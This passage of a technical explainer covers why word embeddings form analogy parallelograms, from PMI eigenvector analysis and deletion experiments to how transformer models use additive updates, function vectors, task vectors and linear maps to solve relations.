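| queen | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. Take the femaleness values, (−1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying them by the row for *man* and adding up gives −2.25 + 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.25 = −2, which is twice the value for *man*. The other rows also double their values, so this list is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is 2. Each of the four terms in the formula corresponds to one eigenvector:

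| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Femaleness | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Royalty × femaleness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The best K-dimensional least-squares embedding keeps the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvector provides one coordinate. In this example, each of a word's coordinates is its entry in the table above times the square root of the matching coefficient in the formula, so the four coordinates are 1, ±0.71, ±0.71 and ±0.5.

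The number of dimensions then determines what happens to the analogy:

- **Two dimensions (constant and royalty).** *Man* and *woman* have the same vector, as do *king* and *queen*, so the offset is zero.
- **Three dimensions (adding femaleness).** The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are both (0, 0, 1.41), and the parallelogram is exact.
- **Four dimensions (adding the product).** The offsets are (0, 0, 1.41, −1) and (0, 0, 1.41, 1), and the cosine between them is only 0.33.

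The four-dimensional embedding reproduces M perfectly, but the four words no longer form a parallelogram. The point *woman* − *man* + *king* is 2 units from *queen* but only 1.73 from both *king* and *woman*, so 3CosAdd would return *queen* only because it excludes *king* and *woman*. Weaker attributes distort the parallelogram less, and if both had strengths below one third, *queen* would be the nearest word even without the exclusion.

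### Why the logarithm helps

Taking the logarithm turns the product of two factors into a sum:

log M = log(1 + 0.5a₁b₁) + log(1 + 0.5a₂b₂).

Since a₁b₁ is either 1 or −1, the first logarithm has only two possible values, log 1.5 and log 0.5. Any function with two values can be written as a straight line, in this case −0.144 + 0.549a₁b₁. The same is true of the second logarithm, so

log M = −0.288 + 0.549a₁b₁ + 0.549a₂b₂.

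The term that mixed royalty with femaleness has disappeared. Each word now has coordinates of ±0.74 for royalty and ±0.74 for femaleness, so the four words form a square. The embedding can't represent the constant term, which is negative and so has no real square root, but a constant would cancel from every offset.

The difference between M and log M grows with the number of attributes. Eight attributes make 256 words, and M has 256 eigenvectors: one constant, eight for single attributes, 28 for products of two, 56 for products of three, and so on. In log M, only the constant and the eight single-attribute eigenvectors have nonzero eigenvalues. A PMI embedding with at least eight dimensions therefore has exact parallelograms, regardless of how strong the attributes are.

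The order of M's eigenvectors depends on the strengths of the attributes, because each eigenvalue is proportional to the product of the strengths involved. If every strength is about 0.5, the single attributes come first and the products of two attributes, at about 0.25, come later. But if three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two (0.72) comes before the third attribute, so keeping enough dimensions to include all three attributes also includes that product. Real text is probably closer to the second case, because its eigenvalues vary widely.

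Including the products doesn't immediately ruin the analogies. In a simulation with eight attributes of almost equal strength, Korchinski and colleagues still got perfect accuracy from M after including all 28 pairwise products. Accuracy stayed perfect because only one of the seven products that involve femaleness, the one with royalty, changes in opposite directions in the two pairs, so the cosine between the offsets is 0.78 rather than 0.33. When the strengths varied widely, M typically never reached perfect accuracy.

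### M and log M on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues ran the same comparison on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google questions. Log M gave more accurate analogies than M, as the model predicts.

It is less clear how strict their test was. Their accuracy formula takes the word nearest to B − A + C in the whole vocabulary, without excluding A, B or C. If their program did the same, high scores would be good evidence for the parallelogram, because other embeddings do poorly on that test. But researchers exclude the inputs so routinely that the formula may simply omit this step. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Wikipedia study, does include the exclusion in its formula. The choice could also affect the comparison between M and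 log M, since excluding the inputs in the four-word example hides the damage that the product term does to M.

The advantage of the logarithm also depends on how researchers treat words that never occur together. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio first, so the lowest possible value was log 0.01, or about −4.6, instead of minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues compared several targets using 2 billion words of Wikipedia, 10,000 words of vocabulary and 200 dimensions:

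| Method | Accuracy on the Google set |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Factorising a bounded version of PMI | 66.3% |
| Factorising positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Factorising plain PMI | 8.4% |

They attribute the poor result for plain PMI to word pairs that almost never occur together, whose PMI values are so negative that a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on them.

The bounded version, which they call M*, avoids this problem. With equal weights for real and random pairs, it is

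M* = 2(M − 1) / (M + 1).

M* is −2 for words that never co-occur, 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, and never more than 2. When co-occurrence is close to chance, M* nearly equals PMI. It also keeps most of the benefit of the logarithm. In the four-word example, the coefficient of each attribute is 0.492 and the coefficient of their product is 0.035. With all four eigenvectors, the cosine between the two offsets is 0.87, compared with 0.33 for M and 1 for log M. This suggests that using the exact logarithm matters less than shrinking the products and limiting the values for rare pairs.

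### Learning one direction at a time

Karkada and colleagues' main result concerns how word2vec finds these eigenvectors. They simplified its training by replacing its objective with a polynomial that is accurate for small vectors, giving each word the same vector in both roles, and choosing weights that made every word pair count equally. Training this simplified version is equivalent to finding the best low-dimensional approximation to M*. The simplified version scored 65.1% on the Google set, not far below word2vec's 68.0%, and its leading directions were very similar to word2vec's.

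Training starts with tiny random vectors, so all the words begin close to a single point. They then spread out along one eigenvector after another, in order of eigenvalue. The spread along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ follows an S-shaped curve that rises at about time

τ = (1/λ) log(λ/ε),

where ε is the initial spread. If ε is one millionth, the rise comes at about 7.3 for an eigenvalue of 2 and about 13.8 for an eigenvalue of 1, in arbitrary units. Karkada and colleagues proved this for vectors that are already lined up with the eigenvectors. For random starting vectors they gave a less rigorous derivation, but the actual training runs matched it well.

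The first directions the models learned from Wikipedia corresponded to broad topics. The words closest to the first direction were names such as *jones* and *scott*, which suggests biography. The second was about government and the third about geography. A direction for warfare came around tenth or eleventh, and by the hundredth there was no obvious topic.

Because of this order, a large embedding stopped early in training has the same leading directions as a small one trained to the end. A graph of accuracy against the number of dimensions therefore also shows how analogies develop during training.

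Offsets combine several eigenvectors rather than lining up with a single one. Karkada and colleagues found that, for each relation, the offsets of about 30 word pairs behaved like a shared direction plus random noise. A handful of leading eigenvectors supplied most of the shared direction. For verb forms such as *went* and *going*, many of these eigenvectors related to history or change over time. Adding more eigenvectors at first strengthened the shared direction relative to the noise, but later ones added mostly noise. This is one reason compression, which removes the later eigenvectors, can help with analogies.

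Accuracy often stayed high even as the noise grew. With more dimensions, the cosine between B − A + C and D fell sharply, but the other words also moved away from B − A + C, so D was often still the nearest word other than A, B and C. Accuracy can therefore level off while the parallelogram fits steadily worse.

This could also explain why Schluter's largest GloVe embedding did best when she excluded the inputs but worst when she allowed them. If D moves away from the landing point, it can still be closer to that point than the other candidates are, even though C is closer than D more often than before.

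### Noise and missing words

Real co-occurrence counts are noisy, and real vocabularies lack most of the possible combinations of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues tested whether their results still hold under these two conditions.

The simulations added noise by multiplying each co-occurrence probability by a random factor, which adds a random number to each PMI value. The attributes still stand out because each one affects the whole PMI table in a consistent pattern, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, each attribute has an eigenvalue of about 141, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 has eigenvalues only up to about 32. The simulated analogies remained very accurate at about this level of noise, provided that the embedding didn't have too many dimensions. A weaker attribute, with a strength of 0.05, would have an eigenvalue of only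 about 13 and would be lost in the noise.

However, the noise was independent for each word pair, which is the easiest kind to remove. The simulations don't cover errors that affect a whole topic, such as those caused by *queen* occurring near *bee*.

A simulation of missing words started with the 4,096 words that twelve attributes make and kept a random 15% of them, which removed about 98% of the co-occurrence table. Even with some added noise, analogies were very accurate in embeddings with at least twelve dimensions. Without noise, this result is guaranteed because log M for the remaining words is still a sum of the same attribute terms, so the parallelograms stay exact whichever words are missing.

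A bigger gap in the model is that many attributes don't apply to most words. *Table*, for example, is neither male nor female. Korchinski and colleagues therefore also worked out a version in which an attribute can be neutral as well as +1 or −1. To a first approximation, the direction that separates +1 from −1 kept the same eigenvalue.

### Removing the pairs themselves

In the model, sentences that contain both *king* and *queen* hardly affect how an embedding learns the relation between them. With 256 words, there are 128 pairs that differ only in femaleness, and they take up 0.4% of the table. The row for *queen* has more than 250 other entries that also reflect its femaleness. Korchinski and colleagues set the PMI of all such pairs to zero and still got perfect accuracy with eight dimensions. When they removed the pairs in each Google relation from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell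 only slightly.

The idea for this test came from an earlier experiment on actual text. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, used 3 billion words of web text. For each semantic relation in the Google set and BATS, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, and trained a new CBOW embedding on the rest.

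Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, which could lower accuracy by itself. In a second version, they therefore replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. In a stricter version, they replaced every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's vocabulary, such as *Lisbon* and *Spain*. These are some of the results, with the input words excluded as answers:

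| Relation | Original text | Pairs replaced | All combinations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Family terms | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Opposites such as *before*:*after* | 27.6% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Google average | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
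| BATS average | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Word frequencies mattered in some cases. Deleting all combinations of people and their occupations, such as *Plato* and *philosopher*, reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%. With replacement sentences, it fell only to 34.9%.

Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences that contained both words of a pair. They call the overall loss in accuracy marginal and conclude that embeddings don't need examples of a relation to complete analogies about it. The averages support that conclusion better than they support calling the loss marginal. Accuracy fell by a third on world capitals and by nearly half on cities and states. After the deletion, *Madrid* came only fifth for *Australia*:*Canberra*::*Spain*:?, and the top two answers were *Barcelona* and *Valencia*.

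That mistake suggests that the missing sentences mainly helped to match each capital with its country. Much of a 3CosAdd score comes from the similarity between C and D, and *Spain* and *Madrid* probably became less similar once they no longer appeared together. The offset may have changed much less. Chiang and colleagues found that a plot of countries and capitals looked much the same before and after the deletion. Comparing the true offsets with shuffled ones would settle the question, which such plots can't do.

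The experiment still rules out the simplest account, in which the model learns an offset from sentences that state the relation. *Madrid* presumably still occurs near words such as *Spanish* and *government*, and the ratio argument requires only such neighbours.

### Are the attributes independent?

The model's exact parallelograms depend on the assumption that attributes affect neighbours independently. Korchinski and colleagues compared their model with Wikipedia on the range of eigenvalues and the accuracy of analogies, but neither comparison tests that assumption directly.

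Word counts from Chiang and colleagues allow a rough check of the symmetric model. *King* and *queen* have the same royalty value but differ in femaleness, as do *man* and *woman*, so the two pairs should have the same value of M. In the web text, *king* and *queen* appeared together in 5,498 sentences, and *man* and *woman* in 36,189. After adjusting for how common each word is, the association between *king* and *queen* was about 2.9 times as strong as that between *man* and *woman*.

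The general version of the model allows words to attract each other more when they share a rare attribute, and royalty is rare. But if strengths are limited to 1, as Korchinski and colleagues assume, the rarity of royalty can explain a factor of 2 at most. Allowing greater strengths would explain the rest without dropping the assumption of independence. Another possible explanation, though a less interesting one, is that *king* and *queen* often appear together in fixed phrases and card games, which are not attributes in the model's sense.

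Checking whether offsets are parallel is a more direct test, because independence implies a cosine of 1 between them in PMI embeddings. In word2vec, the average cosine was only about 0.3, even for inflections. Sampling noise and compression could explain some of the difference, but words with several meanings also violate the independence assumption. Korchinski and colleagues give the example of *bank*, which appears near financial words in some sentences and river-related words in others.

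They also mention hierarchies as a limitation. The difference between birds and fish matters only among animals, so it can't be an attribute that every word has. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, replaced the independent attributes with a tree of categories, where words that are closer in the tree occur together more often. They proved that for a regular tree the leading eigenvectors first separate the large branches, such as plants and animals, and then smaller ones, such as birds and fish. They found a similar order in word2vec-style embeddings.

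This structure produces no common offset for "is a kind of". Nava and Wyart fitted a curve in which M* falls exponentially with distance on the tree. If the dot products follow that curve exactly, the offsets for *bird*:*animal* and *flower*:*plant* have a cosine of only 0.03. The cosine for *bird*:*animal* and *animal*:*organism* is −0.35, so the second step up the tree partly reverses the first. This fits the weak evidence for consistent offsets between categories and their members.

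Some attributes are continuous rather than binary. Nava and Wyart describe another 2026 study, by Karkada and others, which found that such attributes produce smooth shapes, including circles for the months of the year. A circle has no fixed offset for "next month" either. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around it, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August.

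Nava and Wyart also found that large branches come before small ones in Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. The vectors that the model uses to score each possible next word matched the predicted pattern much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. Simple co-occurrence statistics may therefore shape the vectors of large language models too. But the vectors they examined are fixed, one for each word, so the result doesn't show how a transformer handles a relation while processing a sentence.

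## Do transformer language models solve relations by adding a vector?

To solve an analogy with a static embedding, someone has to do the subtraction and the search separately, whereas a transformer language model can produce the answer itself. If a prompt gives Paris as the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Poland, the model can produce *Warsaw*. To find out whether it computes something like B − A + C, researchers have to examine its internal vectors and, ideally, change them.

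### The residual stream

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each position in the text has its own vector, which starts as the fixed embedding of the token there. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (24 in GPT2-Medium), and each layer adds the outputs of two kinds of component:

- **Attention heads** bring in information from earlier positions in the text.
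- **A feedforward network** processes each position separately.

The vector after layer n is therefore

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the feedforward network).

This running vector is called the residual stream. At the end, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last position's vector with that token's output vector. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

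An offset would fit easily into this design because every layer already works by addition. Suppose the stream represents *China* and a late layer adds a fixed vector o. Apart from a final rescaling, each token's score changes by the dot product of o with that token's output vector, whatever the context. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Score before | Change from o | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
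| China | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Beijing | 7 | +4 | 11 |
| Warsaw | 3 | +4 | 7 |

If the stream represented *Poland* instead, *Warsaw* would start closer to the top, and adding the same vector would move it into first place. The vector raises the scores of capitals in general, and closeness to C determines which capital ranks first, much as in 3CosAdd. If o added only 2 points to each capital, the model would repeat *China*.

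### Moving an update from Poland to China

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided the first direct evidence of such a mechanism. They first decoded the stream after every layer, applying the output vectors as if that layer were the last. When GPT2-Medium was prompted for the capital of Poland, the top token was *Poland* after layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on.

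They divided this process into three stages. In "argument formation", C becomes the top prediction. In "function application", D abruptly replaces it, usually through a feedforward update. In "saturation", the top prediction stops changing. They saw a similar pattern in most of the models they tested, from small versions of GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The switch from C to D tended to happen about two thirds of the way through the layers.

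Decoding shows only that the prediction changes at a certain layer. To test whether the feedforward update causes the change, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that layer 19 added in the Poland example and put it into texts that had nothing to do with capitals. One text repeated "table mug free China", so that the model expected *China* next. They replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, and *Beijing* became the top prediction. They did the same with vectors for capitalising words and for putting verbs into the past tense:

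| Task | Right answer came first | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right answer usually rose even when it did not come first. For world capitals, its average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd.

This evidence is causal and doesn't depend on excluding the input words, because the model could return any token in its vocabulary, including C. When the vector had no effect, C was typically the top token. The low percentages for capitals and past tenses are therefore more impressive than similar scores under 3CosAdd would be.

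The direction of the vector also mattered. In a task where the answer was a colour with a capital letter, removing the feedforward networks from roughly the top third of the layers cut accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the uppercasing vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it gave 0%. In Linzen's tests of static embeddings, by contrast, reversing the offset still gave the correct answer to many plural questions.

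It is less clear that the saved vector represents the step from *Poland* to *Warsaw* in particular. As in the invented example, the vector could be a general push towards capitals, with closeness to *China* determining which capital the model gives. One of the model's errors, giving Vienna as the capital of Armenia, fits this explanation. The method also transferred poorly to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where it worked well for uppercasing but had weak effects on capitals and past tenses. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) examines theoretically why training would lead a transformer to recall facts by this kind of addition.

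### Tasks without the additive pattern

GPT2-Medium correctly answered 73% of questions about people's nationalities and 71% of questions about countries' official languages. But C did not rise towards the top in the middle layers on either task, or on a third task that involved identifying what kind of animal something was. In all three tasks, several inputs share an answer, so no fixed offset can map every input exactly to its answer. The model evidently solves these tasks another way, and some later work represents relations with matrices instead of a single added vector.

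Being one-to-one isn't enough for a relation to produce the pattern either. Plural nouns showed it only some of the time, although inflections have the most consistent offsets in static embeddings. Merullo and colleagues decoded the residual stream for these extra tasks but did not report transplanting any updates, so this evidence is correlational.

The pattern also disappeared when the prompt contained the answer. If the text stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, *Warsaw* ranked first from layer 16 onward, and *Poland* never ranked first before that. Attention can copy such an answer from earlier in the text. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, accuracy on the colour task fell by 17% if the answer was in the prompt and by 73% if it was not.

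### Extracting function vectors and task vectors

Two other groups looked for a vector that represents the task itself. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer *Yellow*. To do so, it must first infer from the examples that the task is to name a colour.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a small number of attention heads. Their method has four steps:

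1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and average the output of each head at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
4. Average these effects over all tasks, choose the heads with the largest ones, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

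The result of step 4 is the function vector. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues used ten. They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers and tested it on new words. Some prompts had shuffled examples and others had none:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
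| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These averages over six tasks include only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The effect also carried over to ordinary sentences. After the words *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it.

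Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran a model on a list of examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and saved the whole residual stream vector at the final arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without the saved vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

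In a stricter test, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task but inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task with *-ing* forms, the model produced the *-ing* form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from an uppercasing task, it produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time.

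Both experiments are causal, and neither restricts the model's answers. Without a function vector, GPT-J often repeats the input word, for example answering *Sunday* when given *Sunday*, so the vectors must also counteract that tendency.

Less is known about how the model builds these vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the question, and proposes a training method to make them cleaner. The choice of heads seems fairly robust. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without shuffled prompts, by measuring how far their outputs deviate from a prediction of average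 behaviour. Seven to ten of the top ten heads stayed the same when the selection was repeated with different prompts.

### A vector for a task is not a step between words

In the parallelogram model, adding an offset to C should give a vector near D, with no further computation. A function vector instead seems to start a computation that later layers carry out. The difference is clearest in Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites the vector at the arrow. This doesn't add anything to a vector for *corn*, so later attention heads still have to retrieve the word from earlier in the prompt.

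Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that function vectors are not word offsets:

- **They work for relations that rule out an offset.** Opposites are symmetric, so they can't have a fixed offset, but one function vector produces them in both directions. Another gives the next item in a sequence even when the sequence loops back to its start, which a fixed offset can't do either: *Monday* after *Sunday*, *January* after *December* and *a* after *z*.
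- **They don't work in late layers.** An ordinary offset should work just as well near the output, where little remains except scoring the tokens. The effect of a function vector falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the layers. Merullo and colleagues' updates do the opposite, working in late layers and having little or no effect in early ones.
- **They do more than favour a type of word.** Decoding the vector for capitals gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*, which looks like a general push towards capitals. Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens to the same degree. For opposites, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%.

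The first argument assumes that a word has the same vector as an input and as an output. A transformer can use different vectors for the two, which could allow a fixed offset that would otherwise be impossible. The evidence from late layers doesn't depend on that assumption. The third argument is weakest for capitals, where the imitation vector still scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real one, because much of the effect comes from pushing the model towards capitals in general.

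Function vectors can form parallelograms of their own, though the corners are tasks instead of words. Take a list of countries, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to give the capital of the first item, and a third is to copy the last item. The analogy is then

*copy first*:*capital of first*::*copy last*:*capital of last*.

Todd and colleagues calculated B − A + C from three function vectors and used the result as the fourth. In GPT-J, it sometimes worked better than a vector extracted from examples of the fourth task:

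| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Make plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

Results varied between models. For capitals, the calculated vector scored 37% in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 73% for the extracted vector, but the two were about equal in the 70-billion version. The parallelogram is therefore not reliable, but this is one of the few causal tests of one inside a language model. Todd and colleagues suggest that the parallelogram works when choosing an item and transforming it are separate operations.

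### Parallelograms in part of the vector

The classic analogy test also works on a transformer's internal vectors, though less well than one might expect. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) took vectors from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b for words that followed short openings such as "She travelled to". They tested whether, for example, *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* came closest to *Beijing*. Accuracy was 47% with the raw vectors.

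They suspected that information about spelling and grammar was interfering. For example, suppose one coordinate represents meaning and another spelling, and two offsets are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The offsets have the same meaning coordinate, but the cosine between them is −0.6. If we drop the spelling coordinate, the cosine becomes 1.

To isolate meaning, Feucht and colleagues used "concept induction heads", which are attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words. Each head has a matrix that determines what it takes from a vector and adds to the model's residual stream. They summed the matrices of 80 of these heads and multiplied every word vector by the result. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic did about as well as the model did with five examples in the prompt.

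A similar matrix from heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as *code*:*coding*. Either matrix worked for plural nouns, but only the token-copying one worked for verb endings such as *search*:*searches*. Reducing the matrices to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions did not hurt performance. Interference of this kind might also help explain why internal vectors predicted human ratings of analogies so weakly in Liu and colleagues' study.

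The candidates included the input words, and the wrong answers were often input words. But the search covered only the words used in that task, which is much easier than searching a full vocabulary. The result is also correlational, since it shows that an outside calculation can find a parallelogram in the vectors but not that the model uses it to answer questions.

### Swapping one part of a structure

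Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain additive analogies by supposing that a vector represents a set of slots, called roles, and their contents, called fillers. In "the actor will see the chef", *actor* fills the subject role and *chef* fills the object role.

Each filler and each role has its own vector. To combine the two, one multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role, which gives a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole is the sum of these tables, followed by a linear transformation. The number sequences 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 are then

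A = f(3) ⊗ r(first) + f(1) ⊗ r(second) + f(0) ⊗ r(third)
B = f(3) ⊗ r(first) + f(5) ⊗ r(second) + f(0) ⊗ r(third).

Subtracting A from B leaves [f(5) − f(1)] ⊗ r(second). If C is 2 1 7 and D is 2 5 7, subtracting C from D leaves the same difference because the other parts cancel again, so the four sequences form a parallelogram.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks they had trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The nearest vector to B − A + C was the right one 99.2% of the time, with the input sequences allowed as answers. They also fitted the filler-role formula to the networks' internal vectors and replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones. The networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time, which is causal evidence that the formula captures what these networks use.

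The tests on language models used simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent whole sentences, but as little as about 60% for ordinary language models. In ModernBERT, one of the sentence models, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.3 for inflections in word2vec. The analogy test on these models was correlational, though it too allowed the input sentences as answers.

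Replacing one subject with another is a much simpler relation than the one between a country and its capital. Applying the theory to *king* and *queen* would require treating sex and rank as roles, with "female" and "royal" among their fillers. That would be very close to Korchinski and colleagues' idea that words are bundles of independent attributes, and it would have the same difficulty with words like *bank* or *table*. The sentences avoid this difficulty because their grammar makes the roles obvious.

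### Transformers trained on invented analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to see when analogies appear. They invented two groups of ten entities. Each entity in the first group had a counterpart in the second, and the relations within the two groups were identical. The training data stated these relations and most of the links between counterparts, using a special token to mark the links. The test was to complete a link that the model had never seen.

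The models, which had a single layer and one attention head, first memorised the training data, then learned to combine two known relations, and only later learned to complete the missing links. This last ability was fragile. It appeared with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers, hardly ever with 64, and less easily with 512. It did not appear when there were only 100 kinds of relation, or when 90% of the links were missing. The standard setting has ten links and holds back 10%, which would leave only one link to test in each run, so its results depend on very few cases.

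Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model finds the counterpart D of an entity C by adding the vector of the special token:

D ≈ C + (special token).

As accuracy improved, the cosine between D − C and the special token's vector rose, and so did the attention from that token to C. The model could return any token, including C. But addition is a natural solution for such a small network, because its only layer adds what attention retrieves to the special token's own vector. Unlike word2vec, the network was also trained directly on the links.

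Minegishi and colleagues also measured "Dirichlet energy", the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. They report that it fell before analogies emerged, and that it also fell in the later layers of the language model Gemma 2 as the right answer became more probable. Dirichlet energy is lowest when counterparts have the same vector, which leaves no offset between them. The Gemma 2 results therefore show that C and D get closer together, which is not evidence that their offsets are parallel. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about mechanisms is mainly correlational.

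### Matching arrangements with different directions

Two groups of words can also have a similar internal arrangement without sharing any offsets. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in descriptions of water and temperatures in degrees. *Icy water*:*boiling water*::*1°C*:*100°C* is a reasonable analogy, so the parallelogram model predicts that the two offsets are parallel.

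They represented each concept by a steering vector, which is the average internal vector from texts that express the concept minus the average from texts that don't. They then calculated offsets within each group and measured the similarity between every pair of offsets in that group. If the step from icy to boiling water resembles the step from cold to hot water, the corresponding steps between temperatures should resemble each other too. The comparison doesn't require a water offset to point in the same direction as a temperature offset.

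In a version of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, the two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62. Shuffling which temperature belonged to which description gave an average of 0.31, and only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. The shuffled average is well above zero because two offsets that share a word tend to be similar whatever the pairing. However, the average cosine between matching water and temperature offsets was only 0.07, so the two sets of offsets had similar arrangements but did not form parallelograms.

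Cowley and colleagues found the same combination for three common metaphors, including the one that treats arguments as wars, where *attack* corresponds to *criticise* and *defend* to *justify*. The temperature and metaphor results also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The result for one metaphor, which treats ideas as food, was less robust because it lost statistical significance at one of the layers tested after they removed a single pair with a poor steering vector.

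More conventional analogies did worse. Cowley and colleagues matched roles across five professions, as in *doctor*:*patient*::*lawyer*:*client*, and only two of the ten pairs of professions beat their shuffled baselines. The researchers suggest that the professions were too similar for the method to isolate the shared roles. The test also had little statistical power because each profession had only six roles.

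None of these comparisons retrieves a word, so excluding the inputs is not an issue. They are also purely correlational, and Cowley and colleagues say showing that the model uses the matching arrangements would require evidence from its circuits.

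## When is a relation a linear map instead of a fixed offset?

If s is the vector of a pair's first word (the subject) and o is the vector of its second (the object), then in the parallelogram model o = s + b, with the same offset b for every pair. A more general rule multiplies s by a matrix before adding the constant:

o = Ws + b

W is a matrix, a table of numbers, and each coordinate of Ws is the dot product of s with one row of W. The identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves s unchanged, so a fixed offset s + b is the special case of Ws + b in which W is the identity. Strictly, Ws is linear and Ws + b is affine, but researchers often call both linear.

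Take the relation between cities and countries, with invented vectors whose first coordinate represents the country. Lyon is at (1, 2), Marseille at (1, −2) and Munich at (−1, 1), while France is at (1, 0) and Germany at (−1, 0). Let b be zero and let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so that it keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero:

- W × Lyon = (1, 0) = France
- W × Marseille = (1, 0) = France
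- W × Munich = (−1, 0) = Germany

A fixed offset could map Lyon and Marseille to the same vector only if their vectors were already equal. The matrix W can map them to the same vector because it discards the difference between them, (0, 4), by turning it into zero.

Matrices can represent other relations that a fixed offset can't. A matrix that reverses the sign of one coordinate can turn *up* into *down* and *down* into *up*, and if the months are evenly spaced on a circle, a rotation by 30 degrees moves each month to the next. But a matrix gives only one output for each input, so it can't map France to both Lyon and Marseille.

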